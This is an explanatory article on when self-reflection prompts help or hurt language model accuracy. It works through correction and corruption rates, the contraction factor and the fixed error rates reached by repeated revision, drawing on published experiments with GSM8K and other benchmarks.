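# When self-reflection prompts fail to reduce errors in language models

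## How a self-reflection prompt works and what counts as self-correction

A self-reflection prompt asks a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to review its own answer and revise it if needed. A user sends a question, receives an answer, and then sends something like "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model produces a second answer, which may repeat the first or replace it. Researchers call this procedure self-correction. It is appealing because it requires only some extra text, and nobody has to retrain the model, write a test or look anything up. The quoted wording comes from Kim, Baldi and McAleer's *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023), and many later experiments reuse or slightly vary it.

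### Why the first answer matters to the review

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes two ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. A low temperature makes the likely tokens even more likely. Sampling can give different answers to the same question.

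For a context x and an answer made of tokens t₁ to t_K, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(t₁, …, t_K | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(t_K | x, t₁, …, t_K₋₁)

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just produced, so an early mistake stays in the context of every later step. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that solutions which go off course soon become unrecoverable.

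A review prompt lets the model go back over its first answer in new text. The model generates this critique the same way it generated the answer, by sampling from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. That text now includes the question, the instruction to look for problems, and the first answer, whether right or wrong. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) have not changed, and the prompt adds no new facts about the problem.

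### Answer, critique, revise

The usual loop calls the model three times. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with this problem: Valerie earns $5,000 a month, which is half of what her brother earns. Their mother earns twice as much as Valerie and her brother combined. How much do all three earn per month in total?

In the first call, the model receives only the question. It correctly calculates $10,000 for Valerie's brother, $15,000 for Valerie and her brother combined, and $30,000 for their mother, but gives $30,000 as the total. In the second call, the script adds the review prompt, and the model outputs a critique stating that the sum should include Valerie, her brother and her mother. In the third call, the script adds "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer", and the model adds the three salaries to get the correct total, $45,000.

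A self-reflection prompt can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It first answered correctly that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. After the same review prompt, it wrongly said that it had made a mistake. It correctly noted that a pack of four lasts two days, but then multiplied the daily cost by 15 packs instead of 30 days. Its revised answer was $37.50, and a reader could not tell from the tone of the two critiques which one to trust.

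Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, write the loop as equations. Leaving out the instructions that go with each call, they amount to this:

- y₀ = M(x), the first answer to question x;
- f₀ = M(x, y₀), the feedback on that answer;
- y₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀), the revised answer.

The same model, M, writes every draft and critique. In later rounds, the prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques, which is meant to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes. The first draft takes one call and each round adds two, so n rounds take 2n + 1 calls.

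Some versions skip the written critique and go straight from the old answer to a new one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-call form for logic puzzles and word games and the three-call form for harder reasoning questions. The review prompt also varies. An instruction to "find problems" presupposes that there are some, whereas one alternative that Huang and colleagues tried begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". Every version also needs a rule for when to stop, which can be a fixed number of rounds, the model's own judgment that the answer needs no more work, or a signal from outside. With an outside signal, the experiment no longer tests whether the model can correct itself without help.

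### Who judges the answer

The verifier is whatever judges an answer right or wrong. Huang and colleagues gave the name *intrinsic self-correction* to the setting in which the model is its own verifier and revises its answer without a tool, a human, another model or an answer key. Stav and colleagues still use that definition in 2026. It covers the ordinary case in which a person types "are you sure?" into a chatbot and has no other way to check the answer.

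An *oracle label* is the true answer, used during an experiment to decide whether revision should stop. A script compares each draft with the answer key. If they match, the loop ends; if not, the model gets another review prompt. Right answers are never reviewed, so revision can correct wrong answers but can't make right ones wrong. Someone who already has the key has little reason to ask the model, and Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such set-ups as unrealistic in their survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

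In practice, people can give a model feedback from tools. A code interpreter that runs a program and returns an error message, or a search engine that returns a page, adds information to the context that the model did not supply. A second model or a human can also write the critique. All of these can be useful and are often called self-correction too, but a gain from them is not evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

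Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the information available to the reviser. If a system can search the web only while revising, an improvement may just show that searching helps, and searching could have improved the first answer too.

Prompting also differs from training. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, sort methods by when the correction happens: during training, while the model is generating an answer, or after the answer is complete. A self-reflection prompt belongs to the last group. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training alters them and so affects how the model behaves on every later question. Reasoning models have made this distinction harder to see from outside, because developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs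 that score well), to write a long chain of working before they answer. That working may already contain checks and second attempts, which Stav and colleagues suggest is one reason a separate review may add less to a strong model.

### The proposals of 2023

Three papers from March 2023 made the idea popular.

*Self-Refine* is the purest example of a self-reflection method: one model drafts, criticises and rewrites its answer for up to four rounds. Madaan and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Their prompts included worked examples of feedback that named a specific fault and a concrete remedy, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula. This kind of feedback worked better than generic advice. The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from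 25.4 to 74.6, but its solve rate on mathematics only rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The large improvements were mostly in tasks like dialogue, where judges compare two texts and there is no single right answer.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was designed for agents, models that act over many steps and can try again. An evaluator scores each attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note stays in memory for the next attempt. The evaluator differed by task. For programming, it included unit tests that the model had written; for household tasks in a text-based simulation, one version used a simple rule that flagged an agent stuck in a loop. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method solved 91 percent, against 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. On questions from Wikipedia, where each attempt was compared with the correct answer, it gained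 20 points.

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted language models to operate a computer by clicking buttons and filling in forms on simulated web pages. Their loop, called Recursive Criticism and Improvement, also raised scores on all eight sets of reasoning questions they tried. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.95 to 85.43 percent, but the loop stopped once the answer matched the answer key, and later tests found that the gain depended on this stopping rule.

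These results raised hopes partly because the methods needed no access to the weights, so anyone who could send text to a model could use them. They also resembled the way people redraft an email. A more serious argument was that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This is true for some problems. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula can be very hard, while checking a proposed set of values is simple. The advantage is much smaller for the problem about Valerie's family, since the obvious way to check $45,000 is to work out the salaries again. Huang and colleagues objected by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one at the start. One possible reply is that a model generates its answer partly by chance and builds on its early steps, so a second pass might recover a correct answer that the first one lost. Experiments are needed to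 find out whether this happens often enough to help.

Liangming Pan, the first author of the 2023 survey, later told *Communications of the ACM*, in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that the common belief had been that models "can correct their own mistakes by themselves". *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents Self-Refine as a technique that leads to better and more reliable outputs.

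### The benchmarks and the two rival methods

Four sets of questions recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
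- CommonsenseQA, from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues' *CommonsenseQA* (2018), has 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge with five options each, such as where one would not want a fox (a hen house).
- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues' *HotpotQA* (2018), has about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

Each question has a fixed answer, so a script can mark thousands of responses before and after a review.

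Chain-of-thought prompting, often discussed alongside self-correction, is another way to get better answers from a model without changing the model. It leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by putting a few worked solutions into the prompt. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it gave the answer directly and 9, the correct number, when it wrote out the steps. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect by adding only "Let's think step by step". When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, as one would expect if text can influence only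 the tokens that follow it.

Self-consistency, the second method, is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of thought for the same question and took the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to lead to the same answer more often than faulty ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction, because the model never critiques or revises an answer and generates each sample without seeing the others. They treat it as a competing method. A round of answer, critique and revision takes three calls, which could instead produce three independent answers for a vote.

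Before a review can meet the demanding standard of beating a vote, it has to leave fewer wrong answers than it found. Stav and colleagues ran the three-call loop on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, review changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so the share of wrong answers rose from 65 to 65.5 percent. With DeepSeek V3.1, review corrected 7 percent of all answers and spoiled 3.25 percent, so the share of wrong answers fell from 61 to 57.25 percent. Counting only the corrected answers would make Claude Haiku 4.5 look like the better reviser. The contraction factor accounts for changes in both directions. It is the ratio of wrong answers after a round of review to wrong answers before it, so the round reduces errors when the factor is below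 one.

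## The contraction factor: when one round of revision reduces errors

The contraction factor, κ, is the error rate after one round of revision divided by the error rate before it. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong at first and 30 wrong after a review, κ is 30/40, or 0.75. Most papers on self-correction report the change in accuracy instead, which can make very different results look alike. A gain of two percentage points removes a fifth of the errors of a model that was 90 percent accurate, but a twentieth of the errors of a model that was 60 percent accurate.

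The name comes from mathematics, where a contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Applying the rule repeatedly leads towards a single point that the rule leaves unchanged. For a review prompt, the distance that matters is the error rate's distance from zero, and κ is the factor by which one round multiplies it. The resemblance is loose, because κ depends on the starting error rate and can differ between rounds. If reviews keep changing some right answers to wrong ones, the error rate levels off above zero over repeated rounds, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for constant rates.

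### Corrections and corruptions

The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The corruption rate, d, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. If e is the error rate before the review, the wrong answers afterwards consist of the wrong answers that the model failed to correct, e(1 − c), and the right answers that it spoiled, (1 − e)d. Adding them gives the new error rate:

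e₁ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Dividing by e gives the contraction factor:

κ = e₁/e = 1 − c + d(1 − e)/e

If the review never spoiled a right answer, κ would be 1 − c. The last term adds the damage, multiplied by the number of right answers for every wrong one. Accuracy, p, equals 1 − e, so this multiplier is p/(1 − p), and κ is below one only if

c > d · p/(1 − p)

When the two sides are equal, the model corrects as many answers as it corrupts, so κ is exactly one, which is the break-even condition. To reduce errors, the model has to correct more answers than it corrupts.

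These results follow from counting right and wrong answers before and after a review, so they hold for any set of graded answers, however the model works. Several researchers have arrived at the same equation in different notation. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote the accuracy after revision as a weighted average of how often a model keeps a right answer and how often it fixes a wrong one. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derived the break-even condition and credits Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng with deriving it independently.

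Suppose a review corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and corrupts 5 percent of right ones, so c = 0.30 and d = 0.05. If a model initially answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the review corrects 30 of its 100 wrong answers and corrupts 45 of its 900 right ones, which leaves 115 wrong. The error rate rises from 10 to 11.5 percent, so κ is 1.15. If a model initially answers only 600 correctly, the review corrects 120 of its 400 wrong answers and corrupts 30 of its 600 right ones, which leaves 310 wrong. The error rate falls from 40 to 31 percent, so κ is 0.775.

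With these two rates, the review reduces errors if accuracy starts below c/(c + d), or about 86 percent, and adds errors if it starts higher.

### Why accurate models are easier to harm

A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The multiplier p/(1 − p) grows slowly at first and then very fast:

| Accuracy before review | Right answers per wrong answer | Correction rate needed to break even if d = 0.05 | κ if c = 0.30 and d = 0.05 |
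|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.775 |
| 75% | 3 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 1.15 |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 1.65 |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 5.65 |

Reitich points out that at 95 percent accuracy, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, increases total errors even if the model corrects every original error. At 99 percent accuracy, the limit is about 1 percent.

Real models show the same pattern. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers to yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause). Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the combinations had the same correction rate, 35.0 percent. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89 percent accuracy on BoolQ, corrected 122 answers and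 corrupted 159, so κ was about 1.11. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17 percent on GSM8K, corrected 381 answers and corrupted 44, so κ was about 0.69. The smaller model corrupted a larger share of its right answers, 19.1 percent compared with 5.4 percent, but its errors still fell because it had few right answers to begin with.

Those two models worked on different tasks. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo both on GSM8K, with a second prompt that just asked the question again. Llama's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3 percent for Llama. But it corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong answers, and it needed to correct about 47 percent to break even, slightly more than the 44.9 percent Llama corrected.

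Revision can still help a highly accurate model. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5 72B started at 95.7 percent accuracy and corrected only 7.5 percent of its errors. But it corrupted only about 0.1 percent of its right answers, so its accuracy rose to 95.9 percent. Llama 3 70B rose from 90.7 to 92.7 percent despite a corruption rate of 2.7 percent, because it corrected almost half of its errors. For an accurate model, a small reduction in d helps more than a large increase in c. At 95 percent accuracy, cutting the corruption rate by one percentage point lowers κ as much as raising the correction rate by 19 points.

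The break-even condition also weights every answer equally. Someone who runs a review over working software may mind a new fault more than an old one that remains. Zhang allows for this by weighting each corruption relative to a correction, though the weight is one in the experiments. If a corruption counts twice as much as a correction, the correction rate needed to break even doubles.

### Reitich's paired audit

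Accuracy before and after a review is not enough to work out c and d. The two figures give the difference between corrections and corruptions, but they only limit how large each can be. Reitich worked out these limits for one published GPT-4 result. A κ of one can therefore come from very different behaviour. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers to GSM8K before the review and the same 533 afterwards, because the procedure kept every first answer it could read. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a κ close to one on the hard multiple-choice questions described earlier, but the review changed 26 percent of all answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

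Reitich's remedy is a paired audit. The experimenter marks the same tasks before and after a model call, using the same rule, such as a match with an answer key or a program passing its tests. The experimenter then counts how many answers stayed wrong, went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong, and stayed right. Both marks must apply to the answer itself. If the second call only returns a verdict on whether the answer is correct, the counts measure how well the model judges answers, and c and d are undefined.

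Reitich applied the audit to 500 computer-generated arithmetic problems, with operations nested one to five levels deep. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, first solved the problems alone. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solution in its prompt. The results were very lopsided:

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
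| Stayed wrong | 49 | 64 |
| Corrected | 32 | 263 |
| Corrupted | 114 | 10 |
| Stayed right | 305 | 163 |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |
| Correction rate, c | 39.5% | 80.4% |
| Corruption rate, d | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| κ | 2.01 | 0.23 |

Llama 3.2's errors doubled, from 81 to 163, when it revised its answers after seeing Mistral's solutions. It changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so it would have ended with more errors even if it had corrected all 81 of its original ones. When Mistral saw Llama 3.2's solutions, its errors fell from 327 to 74.

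The new material in this experiment came from another model and the prompt did not ask for a critique, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, but κ is calculated the same way. Both rates changed here along with the starting accuracy, which was the only difference in the worked example. The obvious explanation is that Mistral, working alone, was wrong about two-thirds of the time and so mostly passed on wrong solutions, but the four counts cannot confirm this because they record only what changed.

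The rates can also help someone decide whether to make a second call. Reitich estimated them on two of three sets of generated problems and used them to predict the result on the third, repeating this so that each set was held out once. For Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions, the predicted result was lower accuracy at every level of nesting, so the rule was to keep the first answers. This kept average accuracy at 84.9 percent, whereas always making the second call would have lowered it to 64.9 percent.

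Reitich also tested revision on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. Llama 3.2 wrote a program for each of 960 tasks, and Reitich asked it to revise the 357 programs that passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (7.8 percent) when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 (28 percent) when the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written for the task. Of those 100 programs, 83 still passed when revised without Mistral's material. Only 11 programs failed without the material but passed with it.

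Every program in this test was correct at the start, so the experiment measured d but not c, and it gives no value for κ. The results do show that, to break even across all 960 tasks, the plain revision would have to fix 28 of the 603 programs that had failed, and the revision with extra material would have to fix 100. It is unknown whether either could fix that many.

### Rates belong to a prompt, a task set and a model together

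The evidence indicates that c and d vary with how a model is used, so a κ measured for one use can't be assumed to hold for another. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on finding values that satisfy logical formulas and on the hard multiple-choice questions. On the formulas, it corrected about 74 percent of its wrong answers and corrupted none of its right ones, for a κ of about 0.26. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected about 20 percent and corrupted about 38 percent. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since the formula task had no separate critique step.

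Changing only the prompt can move κ across the break-even value of 1. Yang and colleagues tried two alternatives to asking Llama 3 8B the question again. A prompt that encouraged confidence in the first answer lowered the corruption rate on GSM8K from 8.3 to 6.5 percent, but it also lowered the correction rate from 44.9 to 32.9 percent. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the correction rate slightly, to 47.9 percent, but raised the corruption rate to 22.3 percent. At the model's starting accuracy of 71 percent, κ is about 0.76 for asking again, 0.83 for the confident prompt and 1.07 for the critical prompt, which increased the total number of errors even though it corrected the most.

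The mix of questions also matters, even when the model and prompt stay fixed. Reitich used a single pair of rates to predict Mistral's accuracy after it had seen Llama 3.2's solutions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a new set with the same mix of difficulty, but by 7.1 points on sets whose questions all had the same level of nesting. Using separate rates for each level reduced the latter error to about 3.8 points. A pair of rates from a mixed benchmark can therefore mislead someone whose questions are mostly hard or mostly easy.

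### When κ is hard to measure

Since κ has the initial error rate in its denominator, it becomes erratic when a model makes few errors. If a model gets 5 of 500 questions wrong, κ moves by 0.2 each time a review changes whether an answer is correct. If the model gets none wrong, κ is undefined, and a review can only introduce errors.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, ran into this problem when comparing three models on 500 of the harder GSM8K questions. GPT-3.5 was 66 percent accurate and corrected 45 of its 168 errors, or 26.8 percent. DeepSeek's chat model was 94 percent accurate and corrected 5 of 30, or 16.7 percent. Li concludes that stronger models are worse at correcting their remaining errors. If so, the table of multipliers overstates how much revision helps accurate models, because it holds c constant as accuracy rises. But with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's 95 percent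 confidence interval runs from 6 to 35 percent, which contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5. Li also had the models revise only their wrong answers, so the corruption rates are missing. At DeepSeek's accuracy, five corruptions among 470 right answers would have canceled the five corrections.

Some of the few remaining errors may come from flawed questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 GSM8K questions, discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer key for one more. One problem starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". On most of the 15 benchmarks they examined, flawed questions accounted for more than half of model failures, but models also made real mistakes. A sound review cannot be expected to reach an answer that is wrong or arbitrary. If flawed questions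 caused half of a 95 percent accurate model's errors, the highest realistic correction rate would be 50 percent, and the review could break even only with a corruption rate of 2.6 percent or less.

A larger distortion can come from the marking script, which has to find the final answer in the model's text. If the model reaches its length limit or leaves out the expected format, the script marks the answer wrong. A correct, readable second answer then counts as a correction, even if the reasoning has not changed. Likewise, an unreadable second answer after a correct first one counts as a corruption. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer, mainly in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Reviews seemed to do harm when the prompts tended to cut the revision short, but seemed to help the same models on the same tasks once the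 prompts were repaired. Among the answers that the script could read both times, the effect was small throughout.

They then tested the explanation by forcing the models to state a readable answer from reasoning they had already written. This reduced the gap between the review's apparent effect and its effect among readable answers by a median of 71 percent. In five small tests on two much larger models, accuracy changed by as much as 27.5 percentage points, and none of the change came from answers that were readable both times.

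This is a reason to be careful with Zhang's large gain for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's starting accuracy of 17 percent on GSM8K is strangely low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71 percent for the older Llama 3 8B. Zhang's scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the 381 corrections may have only fixed the format of an answer. Unreadable answers can push κ above or below one, so a careful experiment would report them separately.

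Finally, κ can only be calculated if each answer is marked right or wrong, but the quality of many answers is a matter of degree. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Under its strict score, an answer passes only if it meets all of them. If an essay has ten requirements, a revision that raises the number it meets from four to nine, or lowers it from nine to four, still leaves it a failure, so κ does not reflect either change.

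The two ways of scoring can give opposite results. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first revised its answers, without guidance, the share that passed rose from 8.1 to 8.5 percent, which puts κ just below one. Lee and colleagues also break down the changes in that round, apparently by requirement. In that breakdown, 1.4 percent went from unmet to met and 2.6 percent from met to unmet, so the revision made the answers slightly worse by that measure.

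## What repeated rounds of revision converge to

A second review starts from the error rate that the first one left behind, so its contraction factor usually differs from the first. If the correction rate c and the corruption rate d stay the same, the equation for a single round still gives the whole sequence. Let e(t) be the error rate after t rounds. Collecting the terms in e(t) gives

e(t+1) = d + (1 − c − d) · e(t) = d + α · e(t)

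The multiplier α, equal to 1 − c − d, is the convergence slope. One error rate stays the same from round to round, and this is the fixed error rate:

e* = d/(c + d)

Subtracting e* from both sides of the first equation shows what a round does:

e(t+1) − e* = α · (e(t) − e*)

Each round of revision multiplies the difference between the error rate and e* by α. If α is between zero and one, the error rate moves towards e* from whichever side it started on and never crosses it.

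In the earlier example, c was 0.30 and d was 0.05, so α is 0.65 and e* is 14.3 percent. The table follows two models with these rates, one starting with 10 percent of its answers wrong and the other with 40 percent.

| Round | Error rate from 10% | κ of that round | Error rate from 40% | κ of that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 1.15 | 31.0% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.08 | 25.2% | 0.81 |
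| 3 | 13.1% | 1.05 | 21.3% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 14.2% | 1.00 | 14.6% | 0.99 |

Both models converge, but the first does so by making more mistakes. The slope is 0.65 for both, while κ is above one for the first model and below one for the second. Dividing the recurrence by e(t) gives the link between them:

κ = α + d/e(t)

κ is below one only while the error rate is above e*. Repeated reviews level off at the same accuracy at which a single review breaks even, about 86 percent in this example.

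The error rate shrinks towards zero only if d is zero. Then κ is 1 − c in every round, and with c at 0.30, a 40 percent error rate falls to 28, 19.6 and 13.7 percent over three rounds. Using oracle labels to stop revision makes d zero, because right answers never go back for review. If d were 0.01 with the same c, the error rate would level off at 3.2 percent.

Fast convergence is not good in itself. An answer that was right before the review has a 1 − d chance of being right after it, and one that was wrong has a chance of c. The slope α is the difference between these chances, so it measures how much the new answer depends on the old one. If α is zero, the error rate reaches e* in one round because the first answer has no influence on whether the second is right.

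Individual answers keep changing after the error rate has settled. In the example of 1,000 answers, each further review corrects 43 wrong answers and makes 43 right ones wrong, so someone with a single question could get a right answer in one round and a wrong one in the next.

### Where measured rates would lead

Zhang ran only one round of revision, but the counts are enough to work out where the same rates would lead if they held.

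| Model and task | Errors before | Errors after one round | c | d | α | e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 12.4% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 11.8% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 0.60 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 13.9% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 0.48 | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 57.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.46 | 35.3% |

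On BoolQ's reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected a much larger share of its errors than OLMo 3.1 32B, yet its projected error rate is twice as high. The long-run error rate depends on the ratio of d to c, which equals the number of wrong answers per right answer once the error rate has settled. OLMo's ratio is about 0.07 and Llama's about 0.16.

The last row is the least reliable because that model's high starting error rate may be partly due to unreadable answers. Every value in the last column also depends on c and d staying constant from round to round, and one round isn't enough to test that.

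### Tests over several rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the two rates for single reviews in 2024, then extended their analysis to repeated reviews in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call 1 − d the confidence level and c the critique score. Their recurrence is the one above, written for accuracy instead of errors, and accuracy converges to c/(c + d). They call this limit the upper bound, although accuracy that starts above it will fall to it.

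They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, including GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. They ran only some of the 64 possible combinations because running them all would have cost too much. For each combination, they measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They then ran the five rounds, sampling five responses per question, and the measured accuracy was close to the prediction.

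In another experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B first answers of which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent were right, and accuracy ended at the same value each time. This agrees with the formula, but the procedure would tend to produce this result anyway, because the prompt contained only the latest answer and no record of earlier rounds. Given the same question and previous answer, the model is therefore as likely to give a right answer in round five as in round one, and the influence of the starting answer fades as long as the model sometimes changes its answer. A loop that keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, as Self-Refine does, might behave differently.

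The prompt in the main tests also only repeated the question, without telling the model to look for faults, so the close fit is evidence about repeated questioning more than about critique. Yang and colleagues did try "Are you sure?" with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Accuracy fell over the rounds and levelled off below its starting level, as the formula predicts for a model whose initial error rate is below e*.

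They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", a stronger claim than their formula supports. The formula sets a limit on accuracy for one combination of model, prompt and questions, and that limit may be high. They suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit. For example, the rates they measured in 2024 for Qwen2.5 72B on GSM8K imply that the error rate would eventually fall from 4.3 percent to roughly 1.3 percent. But progress would be slow. With α at about 0.92, five rounds would cover only a third of that distance.

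Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), treat the process as a two-state Markov model. An answer is either correct or incorrect, and its chance of switching depends only on which of the two it is now. Their rule is to run another round only when

c/d > p/(1 − p)

where p is the current accuracy. This is the break-even condition rearranged. If the rates are constant and α is positive, the rule gives the same verdict in every round, because the error rate never crosses e*. A loop that starts out reducing errors goes on reducing them by smaller and smaller amounts, and the only reason to stop is cost.

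Seven models were tested on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while the other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5 percent. A "verify-first" prompt then lowered GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2 percent to zero, which turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2 percent can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so if that is the rate per round, the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

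The GPT-4o-mini experiment is good evidence that corruption caused the model's loss of accuracy, since only the prompt changed. The 0.5 percent figure is less general, because the corruption rate a model can tolerate depends on its accuracy and correction rate. Zhang found gains for OLMo 3.1 32B with a corruption rate of 1.4 percent and for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 4.2 percent. Liu and Meng also suggest that prompts can prevent losses by lowering d, but that gains require a higher c, which probably takes training.

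*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed point to decide whether to revise each answer. A verifier votes several times on whether the answer is valid, and software converts the votes into a probability that it is. The system orders another repair only if that probability is below the fixed point, c/(c + d). The measured fixed point ranged from 95.4 percent in a favorable setting to 28.9 percent in a deliberately harsh one, so an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right is worth revising in the first setting but not in the second.

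In the favorable setting, five mandatory rounds raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B from 74.0 to 87.5 percent. In a harsh setting on GSM8K, where the repair prompt did not suit the task, five rounds lowered it from 70.0 to 11.6 percent. The stopping rule achieved 72.2 percent there, mostly by avoiding repairs. It averaged 0.72 repairs per question, and its 2.2-point gain over making no repairs could have been chance.

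Wu, Shen and colleagues object that a theory with constant rates cannot describe accuracy that rises and then falls. They are right if α is positive, because the error rate then moves in only one direction. In their demonstration, accuracy rose from 45 to 87 percent in two rounds, then fell to 12 percent by the sixth. The collapse shows how much a change in c and d matters, but the experimenters made that change themselves by switching to a mismatched prompt at round three.

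### Why the rates may change between rounds

Rates can change between rounds even if the model and prompt stay the same, because questions differ. Suppose a review never corrupts a correct answer. Half of the wrong answers contain slips that each review has a 60 percent chance of correcting, and the other half come from misunderstandings that no review corrects. As the slips are corrected, c falls from 30 percent in the first round to 17 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third. If c stayed at its first-round value, 66 percent of the errors would be corrected after three rounds, but only 47 percent are. The error rate levels off at half its starting value even though d is zero.

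Corruption can fade for a similar reason, as reviews turn the less stable right answers wrong and the more stable ones remain. In general, each question has its own long-run chance of a wrong answer, and the error rate for the whole set approaches the average of these chances, which can be quite different from the e* calculated from first-round rates.

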